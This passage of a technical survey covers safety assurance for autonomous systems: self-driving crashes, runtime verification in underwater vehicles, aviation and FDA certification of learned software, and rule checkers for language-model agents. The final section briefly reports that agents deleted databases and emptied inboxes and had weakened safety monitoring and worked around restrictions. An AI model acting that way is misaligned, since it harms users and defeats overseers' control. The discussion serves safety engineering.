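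The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 23 metres left, but stopping would have taken 26 metres even when braking at 7 metres per second squared. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and it had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone.

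A braking proof would have failed here because it assumes that the software has the obstacle's position and that the brakes respond within a fixed time, and both assumptions were false. The car also needed a requirement to allow for people who cross where they shouldn't. Software that ignored them could still satisfy a narrow reading of "never causes an accident", since Herzberg had no right of way. The fifth RSS rule closes this loophole by requiring the car to avoid any accident it can, but the rule doesn't help if the software fails to recognise that someone is crossing.

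In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. Up to this point the robotaxi had arguably kept the promise not to cause an accident. It stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started a manoeuvre meant to clear the road after a crash. The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

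Pulling over was the fallback, the part of a Simplex design that is supposed to be safe. The design lacked a requirement that after a collision the car must not move until it has established that nobody is underneath. Proofs about distances cannot supply this requirement, because they start from a state in which the car has not hit anyone and don't cover what it should do after a crash. Cruise added a version of it the following month, when it recalled 950 cars for an update that keeps them stationary after certain collisions. California had already suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging.

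### The price of caution

Uber's one-second delay illustrates a common objection to proved limits, which is that a car that brakes for every conceivable danger is unpleasant to ride in and holds up the traffic behind it. Koopman and colleagues calculate the minimum safe following distance when both cars travel at 25 metres per second. It is 1.4 metres if the rear car brakes well and the front car badly, but 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A car that always stayed 727 metres back would be safe in all these conditions, but other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. Similarly, if cars drove as though a child would run out from behind every parked vehicle, city traffic would come to a standstill.

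Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that caution needs a limit. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which may differ for wet or icy roads. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, argues that well-chosen rules allow agile driving. Having regulators set these values makes part of the safety guarantee a political decision, because whoever sets B also decides which rear-end collisions count as the front driver's fault.

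Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small segments, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, and proving a separate safe distance for each. The car would switch segments as conditions change, or in advance, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. Each proof would cover a narrow set of conditions, and the uncertainty would lie in whether the car had selected the right segment. They admit that this does not remove the uncertainty, but it gives engineers a specific question to test. A company could also start with slow, cautious cars and add faster segments one at a time.

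Pek and Althoff reduce unnecessary braking by intervening as late as possible. Their 1.64% figure is the best evidence that a proved limit need not ruin ordinary driving. Most of the unnecessary interventions came from missing traffic rules and faulty computation, which engineers can fix. But the figure comes from one route on one afternoon, and it depends on how the software treats doubtful sensor readings, which alone caused 18 of the justified interventions.

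### What operators and regulators rely on in 2026

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS as an alternative to counting miles. They wanted driverless cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, and calculated that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving. Nine years later, the main public evidence for the safety of robotaxis is still a count of miles and crashes. Waymo's total by the end of June 2026 was less than 1% of those 30 billion miles.

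US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve driving software before companies use it, but it requires them to report crashes and can order recalls. California also requires permits, which allowed it to take Cruise's cars off the road. The European Union requires approval in advance, and manufacturers must present their safety analysis, test results and safety management processes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which resembles the duty of care that RSS is meant to express in formulas.

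None of these systems makes a formal proof a general requirement for putting a driverless car on the road, although a company can include one in its safety case. The 2022 engineering standard IEEE 2846 comes closest to what Mobileye asked for. It lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but does not set their values.

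## Underwater vehicles that repeat their own verification when conditions change

A fixed safety limit, like the one around a learning driver, can't allow for damage that its model leaves out. A system could instead repeat its own verification whenever something changes and use the result to choose new settings. Researchers have tried this in simulation with unmanned underwater vehicles. Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues point out in *SUAVE* (2023) that people cannot supervise these vehicles once they are under way. The vehicles therefore have to cope with problems such as failing thrusters on their own.

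### A choice of sensors and speed

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, simulated a vehicle that surveys a property of the sea, such as its salinity. Three sensors measure the same property at different rates and energy costs. A faster vehicle finishes sooner but takes fewer measurements per metre, and its speed also affects their accuracy. The software decides which sensors to switch on and how fast to travel, since an operator can't communicate with the vehicle during the mission. It has four requirements:

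- Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- Use at most 120 joules on the sensors every 10 metres.
- Among the configurations that meet both limits, choose the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy and travel time.
- If no suitable configuration turns up within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, stop.

Nobody can prove before launch that the vehicle will meet the first three, because that depends on how well the sensors work later. In the group's method, ENTRUST, engineers therefore verify the controller before launch, and the controller verifies each configuration during the mission.

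### The control loop

Software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own settings in response is known as self-adaptive software. It usually runs a loop of four steps, which work as follows in the underwater vehicle:

1. Monitor: read each sensor's current rate and enter it into a Markov model. Unlike the model used for TaxiNet, this one lets events occur at any moment, at a given average rate.
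2. Analyse: use the model checker PRISM to calculate the expected measurements and energy for every configuration, discard those that break a limit, and pick the cheapest of the rest.
3. Plan: list the changes in order, switching on the sensors it needs, then switching off the others, then adjusting the speed.
4. Execute the plan.

The calculation in the second step is called runtime quantitative verification. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) explain its logic in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*. The software's specification and the assumptions about its surroundings must together imply the requirements. If the assumptions change and the implication fails, the software looks for a new specification that restores it. Calinescu and colleagues write that this gives "irrefutable proof" that the reconfigured software meets the requirements, but the proof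 only covers the surroundings as the software currently estimates them.

### Two sensors and three speeds

Suppose a vehicle has two sensors, each taking 6 measurements a second. Sensor A uses 3 joules per measurement and sensor B uses 2. The share of measurements that are accurate is 90% when the vehicle travels at 1 metre per second, 80% at 2 and 70% at 4. Then sensor B degrades to 2 measurements a second. The table gives the number of accurate measurements and the energy used per 10 metres, ignoring the energy for switching sensors on and off.

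| Sensors | Speed | Both healthy | B degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m/s | 54, 180 J | 54, 180 J |
| A | 2 m/s | 24, 90 J (passes) | 24, 90 J (passes) |
| A | 4 m/s | 10.5, 45 J | 10.5, 45 J |
| B | 1 m/s | 54, 120 J (passes) | 18, 40 J |
| B | 2 m/s | 24, 60 J (passes) | 8, 20 J |
| B | 4 m/s | 10.5, 30 J | 3.5, 10 J |
| A and B | 1 m/s | 108, 300 J | 72, 220 J |
| A and B | 2 m/s | 48, 150 J | 32, 110 J (passes) |
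| A and B | 4 m/s | 21, 75 J (passes) | 14, 55 J |

With the weights from the study's worked example, each configuration's score is its energy use plus 200 divided by its speed, and the vehicle chooses the lowest score among the configurations that pass verification. With healthy sensors, it uses both A and B at 4 metres per second, for a score of 125. After B degrades, this configuration yields only 14 accurate measurements. Two configurations still pass, and the one with the lower score is A alone at 2 metres per second, with a score of 190. If A then failed completely, B could provide at most 18 accurate measurements, so the vehicle would stop.

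### The simulated mission

The vehicle in the study could choose among 147 configurations, each pairing one of 21 speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second with one of seven sensor combinations. It started with sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 metres per second. Calinescu and colleagues changed the sensor rates during 2,100 seconds of simulated time and calculated what would have happened if the vehicle had not adapted.

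| Change | New configuration | Accurate measurements per 10 m without adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows from 4 to 1 per second | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| Sensor 2 slows | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 both slow | Sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s | 7 |

While a degraded sensor was off, the vehicle briefly switched it on from time to time to check whether it had recovered. The group also ran 120 experiments with random costs and three to six sensors. The controller used a suitable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did.

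The comparison with a vehicle that doesn't adapt somewhat favours ENTRUST. Sensor 1 never slowed down in this mission, so a vehicle using only that sensor at a constant 2.1 metres per second would also have met both limits, at a higher cost. But engineers could not have known in advance which sensor would keep working normally.

### Keeping up with the changes

Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, within the 2-second limit. At its top speed the vehicle travels 10 metres in 2 seconds, so it can't go far with an unsuitable configuration before it finds a better one or orders a stop. But the checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to a few hundred configurations.

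Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks acknowledge in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration* that runtime verification is often too slow for real systems. Their software stores recent results (caching), checks likely future changes in advance (lookahead), and accepts a nearly optimal configuration. On a version of the underwater vehicle, caching and lookahead often made choosing a configuration more than ten times faster. Incremental checking also saves time, by reusing results for the parts of a model that have not changed.

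Engineers can also do most of the work before launch by deriving a formula. The 2012 article has an example about software that analyses a patient's data and can raise an alarm. The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm is

(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

where x is the failure rate of the alarm and y that of the analysis. With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, the result is 0.0048, which is within the limit of 0.005. If x rises to 0.042, the result is 0.00503 and the software has to find another alarm service. It only needs to insert new numbers into the formula, which takes almost no time.

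If engineers can list all the relevant faults and settings, they may not need runtime checks. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) analyses a simplified underwater vehicle and its adaptation rules before deployment. The analysis gives operators estimates of mission time and energy use, and some safety guarantees.

### An assurance case with blanks

An assurance case normally argues that a finished system is acceptable for a particular use. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. When a self-adaptive system changes its configuration, part of that evidence no longer applies. ENTRUST therefore produces a dynamic assurance case, a template that engineers partly fill in before launch and the controller completes after every change.

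| Part of the argument | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never deadlocks and finishes every task it starts | Model checking with UPPAAL | Before launch |
| The controller orders a stop if it finds no configuration in time | Model checking with UPPAAL | Before launch |
| The software that runs the controller works | Tests, reusable in other systems | Before launch |
| The current configuration meets the measurement and energy limits at the lowest cost | Calculations with PRISM | After every change |

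The controller stores every version of the argument, so auditors can look up why it chose a configuration. In systems with human supervision, an operator can read the argument before approving a major change.

The template has no blank for a danger that its writers overlooked. The argument also relies on separate evidence that the requirements are right and that the vehicle carries out its commands. For example, a stationary vehicle might drift in a current, and the sensor model can't show whether that is dangerous.

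*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to withdraw claims in an assurance case as well as fill them in. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the claim reopens. Tools then repeat the less demanding proofs, and people review the more demanding ones. So far the group has implemented only the design phase, with a program that rewrites the argument when PRISM's results change. The monitors that would reopen claims during a mission are still a proposal.

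### Late and wrong estimates

In the ENTRUST experiments, the sensors reported their new rates accurately. A real vehicle may have to work out a rate by counting events. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, give the usual formula. If engineers trust their initial estimate λ₀ as much as t₀ seconds of data, and the vehicle then counts n events in t seconds, the new estimate is

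λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

In the two-sensor example, suppose the initial estimate of 6 measurements a second for sensor B carries the weight of 100 seconds of data. After B drops to 2 a second, the old configuration keeps passing verification until the estimate falls below 5.43, which takes about 17 seconds. By then the vehicle has travelled 67 metres. It then switches to B alone at 2 metres per second, which makes matters worse, because the outdated estimate makes this look like the best option. Even though PRISM's calculations would be correct throughout, the vehicle would not stop using the failing sensor until 33 seconds after the drop, when the estimate falls below 5.

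Zhao and colleagues use a range of estimates instead of a single number. If the engineers think their initial estimate may deserve anywhere from 10 to 100 seconds' weight, the low end of the resulting range of estimates falls below 5.43 after about 2 seconds and below 5 after about 3. If a configuration has to pass for the whole range, the vehicle abandons B ten times sooner, but a few missed readings from a healthy sensor could also make it change configuration.

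The rate of rare disasters is harder to estimate because the vehicle has usually never experienced one. Engineers supply only a few statements, such as an 88% probability that the rate of catastrophic damage is below a certain value. Zhao and colleagues prove the highest and lowest estimates that could result from any initial belief consistent with those statements. The true rate can still lie outside this range of estimates, especially if the statements are wrong.

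In a test of the method, a simulated vehicle had to inspect the chains that anchor floating wind turbines and clean them with a water jet. Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle checked whether its plans for the remaining chains stayed within its energy supply and a 5% limit on the probability of catastrophic damage. At the third chain, all eight plans passed before the first attempt, seven passed after that attempt failed, and five passed after the second failed. The third attempt succeeded.

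Engineers often know how a whole system performs without knowing the rates inside its model. In *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) take a fruit-picking robot with a success rate of 80% and an average time of 4.75 seconds over 200 missions, and search for model parameters that would produce these figures. They then use these parameters to estimate the robot's energy use, which nobody had recorded. The parameters can also serve as initial estimates for a robot that keeps learning in use.

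### When the model has the wrong structure

Better rate estimates can't add a missing event to a model. Zhao and colleagues' framework updates its model's rates during the mission, but engineers usually set the model's structure once, before deployment. If silt could block two sensors at the same time and the model treated the sensors as independent, updating the rates would not add the connection. Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish a system that has left its operating conditions from a model that describes those conditions wrongly. They argue that existing monitors and out-of-distribution detectors are not designed for this.

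In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) let a simulated ship change part of its model's structure. The model's situations are defined by how many vessels of two types are nearby and how soon a collision could occur. If the software predicts that the ship will break a requirement, it marks the most dangerous situation as one from which the ship must not continue, which in practice means an emergency stop, and then recalculates. The software may mark up to four situations.

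This restored the requirements in 14 of 20 cases, while a fixed controller failed in all of them. But the requirements were very lenient, since the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to stay below 95%. The "unforeseen" conditions were random changes to probabilities already in the model, so the experiment did not test a new type of danger. In the model, it is also impossible for anything to go wrong after the ship stops.

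*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a new model before each run, for example when a robot enters a building with a different floor plan. The controller is a list of rules written by a language model. PRISM checks the current list on the new map. If the list fails, the software tries stored lists, then asks the language model for a new one, and postpones the run if that fails too. In one example, the software rejected a list with a 79.3% chance of meeting a requirement because the threshold was 80%, and obtained another that reached 82.2%.

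On simulated grid maps that the language model had not seen, about 90% of the checks succeeded, compared with at most 77% for the alternatives. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a controller for the new map. Nobody has to trust the language model, because PRISM checks its output. But engineers still have to describe the type of environment correctly, including how often a robot's moves go wrong. The check also takes place before the run rather than during it.

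*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a project in which the control software of mobile robots in offices and care homes reruns model checking as the robots' maps change.

### Verifying the verifier

A vehicle that verifies its own choices depends on the program that checks them. Zhao and colleagues want this program to be independent of the mission planning and control software, so that one fault is less likely to affect both. In ENTRUST, the controller is a set of four small models, one for each step of the loop. Calinescu and colleagues used UPPAAL to prove nine general properties of these models, plus the rule about stopping. Most of the general properties took several minutes each to prove, and all took less than 12. The vehicle runs the models directly, which avoids errors from translating them into program code.

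But the program that runs them had only been tested. For PRISM and UPPAAL, the assurance case relies on testing and their long record of use. PRISM calculates many probabilities by repeated approximation, and a simple version of this method can stop before it is close enough to the right answer. Arya and colleagues guard against this with interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound. They accept a controller only if the less favourable bound passes.

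Rounding errors can still make the bounds wrong, as they can in neural-network verifiers. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026), which formalises a related method in the theorem prover Isabelle, cites work by Kohlen and colleagues on a formally verified interval-iteration program that accounts for rounding.

Another option is to leave the large program unverified and have it supply a certificate that a small program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) develops certificates for models of this kind. Suppose each attempt to clean a chain succeeds with probability 0.9, causes damage with probability 0.01, and leads to another attempt with probability 0.09. The large program reports that the total probability of damage is at most 0.011. To check this, the small program uses 0.011 as the risk after a retry and calculates 0.01 +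 0.09 × 0.011 = 0.01099. Since the result is no greater than 0.011, the bound is correct, even if the large program made errors while finding it.

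## What aviation and medical regulators accept as evidence for learned software

A regulator must accept the evidence that an airliner or medical device is safe before it enters service. Aviation authorities wrote their software rules for programs that people specify in detail beforehand, so learned software does not fit them. The US Food and Drug Administration has gone further than aviation authorities in letting learned software change after approval.

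### Requirements, code and tests

Software on airliners normally has to satisfy the DO-178C standard. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C* describes it as the main guidance for showing that airborne software meets its requirements, with more effort required where a failure could do more harm. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that the standard sets objectives for each stage of the work, from planning to verification. It doesn't set a permitted failure rate for software.

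Developers start with requirements for the software as a whole and refine them until a programmer can turn them directly into code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code to a requirement. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, this indicates that a test or requirement is missing or that the code shouldn't be there.

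Suppose a warning must sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft either is low or has its flaps set for landing. Four tests are enough to check each condition separately.

| Test | Gear up | Low | Landing flaps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, 1 and 3 only in the height, and 3 and 4 only in the flaps. The correct result changes each time, so code that omits one of the conditions would fail a test. DO-178C requires this level of coverage for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. For less critical software, the tests need only take every decision both ways or run every statement once.

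### Where the chain breaks

A program that runs one of the prototype ACAS Xu networks is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with 0. A single input will usually make some of the network's 300 sums positive and others negative, so one test can exercise every line and both outcomes of the only decision, which is complete coverage. The tester would learn almost nothing from it, because the network's behaviour depends on about 13,000 weights, and no one can trace a value of 0.31 instead of 0.32 to a requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes such functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements. It explains that manufacturers want them for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as perceiving the surroundings in poor visibility.

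Software that keeps learning in flight causes different problems. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer et al., 2015), a study for NASA, reviews the intelligent and adaptive algorithms proposed for civil aircraft and identifies the certification gaps for each approach. According to the study, the barrier to certification comes from the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

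For example, the adaptation rule for a gain like the one in the stability proof is a line of ordinary code, which developers can specify, trace and test. But the correct output for a given input depends on everything that has happened during the flight.

| What the DO-178C process relies on | Frozen network | Gain that adapts in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements detailed enough to code from | No, training data take their place | For the adaptation rule, but not for the gain at a given moment |
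| Code that traces to requirements | Not the weights | Yes |
| A known correct result for each test | Yes, for labelled inputs | Only if the tester also fixes the flight so far |
| Coverage that reveals untested behaviour | No | No |
| The same behaviour in service as in the tests | Yes | No |

In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) found it extremely difficult to say which DO-178C objectives still apply to adaptive systems in general. They could do so for a specific system, so they worked out how adaptation in one controller affects every objective. They also proposed additional objectives for the aircraft system as a whole. Developers would state limits that the software must respect whatever it learns, and verify those limits, which shifts the difficulty from testing the code to writing a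 complete set of limits.

Another remedy is the Simplex design used in cars. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* proposes a monitor that watches a Lyapunov function to detect when the system reaches the edge of a protected envelope, at which point a certified controller takes over from the adaptive one. Rushby thinks it is more or less known how to certify such a system. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) also suggests replacing the fixed list of objectives with an assurance case. Standards work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, but new technology can develop faster than standards do.

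Wilkinson and colleagues noted in 2016 that civil aviation did not use adaptive systems. NASA's decision to fly an adaptive gain on its Moon rocket set no precedent for airliners, because NASA accepted the controller for its own vehicle.

### What a proof is worth

Under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, proof can replace some of the usual evidence. According to AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, developers can claim credit for reducing the testing if they write the detailed requirements in a formal language and prove that the code satisfies them. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests on the A380 with proofs.

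The credit requires a sound method, meaning one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers who replace tests with proofs lose the coverage measurements, so they must show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. They must still test the finished program on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the hardware.

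A proof about a neural network could in principle receive the same credit, but two of these conditions are hard to meet. Network verifiers still produce wrong results, so an applicant would have to justify trusting the tool. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked for ACAS Xu are also far from a complete set of requirements, since satisfying them does not rule out collisions.

### Europe's proposals

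The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to add a kind of evidence it calls learning assurance. According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed shifting attention to the training data and the learning process. Developers would have to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and that a network trained on them will perform adequately on data outside the training set.

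EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, divides the software by the role left to people:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without affecting decisions.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

In 2024, EASA published guidance for the first two of the higher levels. It covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze. The guidance is not law, but EASA's roadmap states that the agency already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

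In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this framework into the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other domains. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

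In June 2026 EASA released a further draft of the guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that extends it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The draft doesn't permit learning in service just by covering reinforcement learning, because developers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

This framework allows formal methods, mainly for showing that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace tried them on a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing. Engineers can write down requirements for such a network, for example that the estimate must not rise as the damage gets worse. They would still lack a specification for a network that reads camera images.

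### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once deployed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It starts with learned AI because developers can assure a fixed version at the design stage, whereas learning AI would need assurance throughout its service life. The roadmap plans the development of methods but does not create a route to approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year study, still describes it as uncertain how to certify such software with confidence.

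Both authorities have taken part in work on a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies behind it, set up their committee in 2019 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE opened a public consultation on the draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). According to The Air Current, the first version covers only frozen models from supervised learning. EUROCAE plans to publish a report by 30 June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The standard is a recommended practice, so it helps an applicant only once an authority accepts it.

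So aviation has begun to build a route for frozen networks, but it has none yet for a safety-critical system that learns in flight.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with medical software. Normally a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a network can easily do that. Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

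1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how they affect each other.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example. The software shows a person how to move an ultrasound probe on a patient's chest and records the image when the quality is good enough. It replaces the skill of a trained sonographer. In one supporting study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients. Cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of the 240 patients.

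The application included a plan for later changes. The FDA's rule for this new type of device requires a protocol that sets the threshold at which a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also state the methods, measures and pass marks for testing changes below that threshold. For example, if the instructions worked less well for patients with obesity and the plan covered retraining to fix this, the manufacturer could add scans of these patients, retrain the network and release the new version if it passed the agreed tests. Software that guided scans of a different organ would have a new purpose and need a new application.

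The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, so a plan could in principle cover a device that learns in use. The FDA would then approve a procedure and its limits, much as the circle criterion covers any gain within a range. But the evidence is statistical, since each new version passes tests on a sample of patients and no proof covers all the versions the procedure could produce.

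Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten retrained versions, all below the required standard, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A plan therefore has to set rules for how often developers may try again and whether they may reuse the same test data.

### Known faults and unknown ones

If engineers discover a fault in a frozen network, such as misreading wet taxiways, every aircraft in the fleet will keep that fault until an authority approves a new version. EASA expects operators to watch for declining performance and for data that drift away from the training data, so they may well know about a fault long before they are allowed to correct it.

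In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reported that five decades of research on adaptive flight control had produced no commercial use of controllers that learn, and attributed this to the unsettled certification process. Wilkinson and colleagues list benefits that passengers might be missing, such as controllers that detect damage and adjust to it. A controller that cannot adapt can handle only the kinds of damage its designers anticipated.

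Freezing software avoids the risk that a correction will introduce an unknown fault, which is why the managers of Deep Space 1 preferred a known deadlock to an untested patch. Fisher and colleagues add that current certification assumes engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand, and that this set stays the same throughout the system's life. Software that learns new behaviour can create hazards outside that set. Freezing also lets investigators examine the exact version that failed.

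The two sides disagree most about damaged aircraft, where adaptation could help most. Rushby considers it impossible to certify an automatic switch that turns on an adaptive controller after damage, and thinks pilots would never use a manual one. Leaving the controller on all the time brings back the problems with DO-178C. Confining it to a protected envelope solves those problems for an undamaged aircraft, but a damaged one may have to leave the envelope to survive, which again requires a decision about when to remove the limits.

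Manufacturers can still make slower corrections to a frozen network by retraining it on the ground and applying for approval, but this delays the correction. A change control plan shortens the delay. It suits Caption Guidance because a few hundred patients are enough to check whether a new version still produces usable images. The most critical aircraft software, by contrast, would need billions of hours of testing after every update.

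Formal verification could help regulators approve retrained networks, because a computer can repeat a proof much faster than a fleet can repeat its flying hours. The best tools now prove or disprove each ACAS Xu property in under two minutes. An authority could approve a list of properties and let the manufacturer release any retrained network proven to have them, though an unsafe network could still pass if the list were incomplete or wrong.

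### Certifying the decisions separately

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each with suitable evidence. In an unmanned aircraft, each layer corresponds to something different that a pilot contributes.

| Layer | What it replaces | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Handling the controls | Simulation, tests and stability proofs |
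| Rules | Knowing and obeying the rules of the air | Model checking of the decision-making program |
| Principles | Airmanship, including when to break a rule | Verified priorities, or tests in difficult scenarios |

The principles layer deals with situations that the rules don't cover. For instance, if an unmanned aircraft is about to crash, it should enter forbidden airspace over empty land rather than come down in a town. If the program represents this priority explicitly, a model checker can verify that the program always follows it.

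Fisher and colleagues base what to verify on how authorities license people. A pilot's written exam tests knowledge of the rules, but software could store the answers without being able to apply the rules, so scenario tests or a proof must show that it follows them. Examiners also take much for granted about people. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because anyone would notice if one came off, but software needs an explicit check for this fault.

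Regulators would also have to supply more precise requirements. An automated air traffic controller could satisfy a rule that no two aircraft get too close by grounding every flight, so Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state how much traffic the system must handle. They consider it out of reach to automatically convert today's standards, which are written in ordinary language for human readers, into formal specifications.

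Fisher and colleagues' proposal would let manufacturers retrain a camera network without repeating the proofs about the rules, as long as the network still meets the proofs' assumptions about it. A group that included Fisher had already verified an agent for unmanned aircraft against a subset of the rules of the air, a step that Fisher and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient. The principles layer is much less developed, and they knew of no proposals for testing it. The scheme also requires designers to write the decision-maker as a separate program with explicit reasons, so it doesn't cover a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, which has no rules layer to certify.

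## Language-model agents: checking actions against formal rules

A language-model agent, like a network that steers directly from camera images, has no separate layer of rules to certify. But it acts through named commands, such as "refund 60 dollars on order 17", and an ordinary program can check each command against a rule before it runs.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and writes a command, or tool call. A surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. The agent adapts by planning as it runs. People let these agents make purchases, change code and edit records. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about a rule checker for agents, cites cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases.

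### Why the model itself is out of reach

Nobody can yet verify the model itself for such tasks, partly because it is too large. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model by current standards, has about 20 billion parameters, roughly 150 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Language models are also transformers, which are hard to verify even when they are small.

The number of possible inputs is also enormous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words can form 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word texts, and an agent may have to read long emails, web pages and programs.

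Even a much faster verifier would need a specification, and the right action depends on what the user wants. Tiffany and colleagues point out that sending money is correct if the user asked to refund last week's sender, but is theft if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox.

Engineers therefore leave the model unverified and put a checker between it and its tools, like the monitor around a learning driver. The checker should run outside the model, because in October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and Anthropic reported that agents had worked around restrictions.

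### Before, during and after a run

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes checks before, during and after a run. The meaning of a proof depends on when the check takes place.

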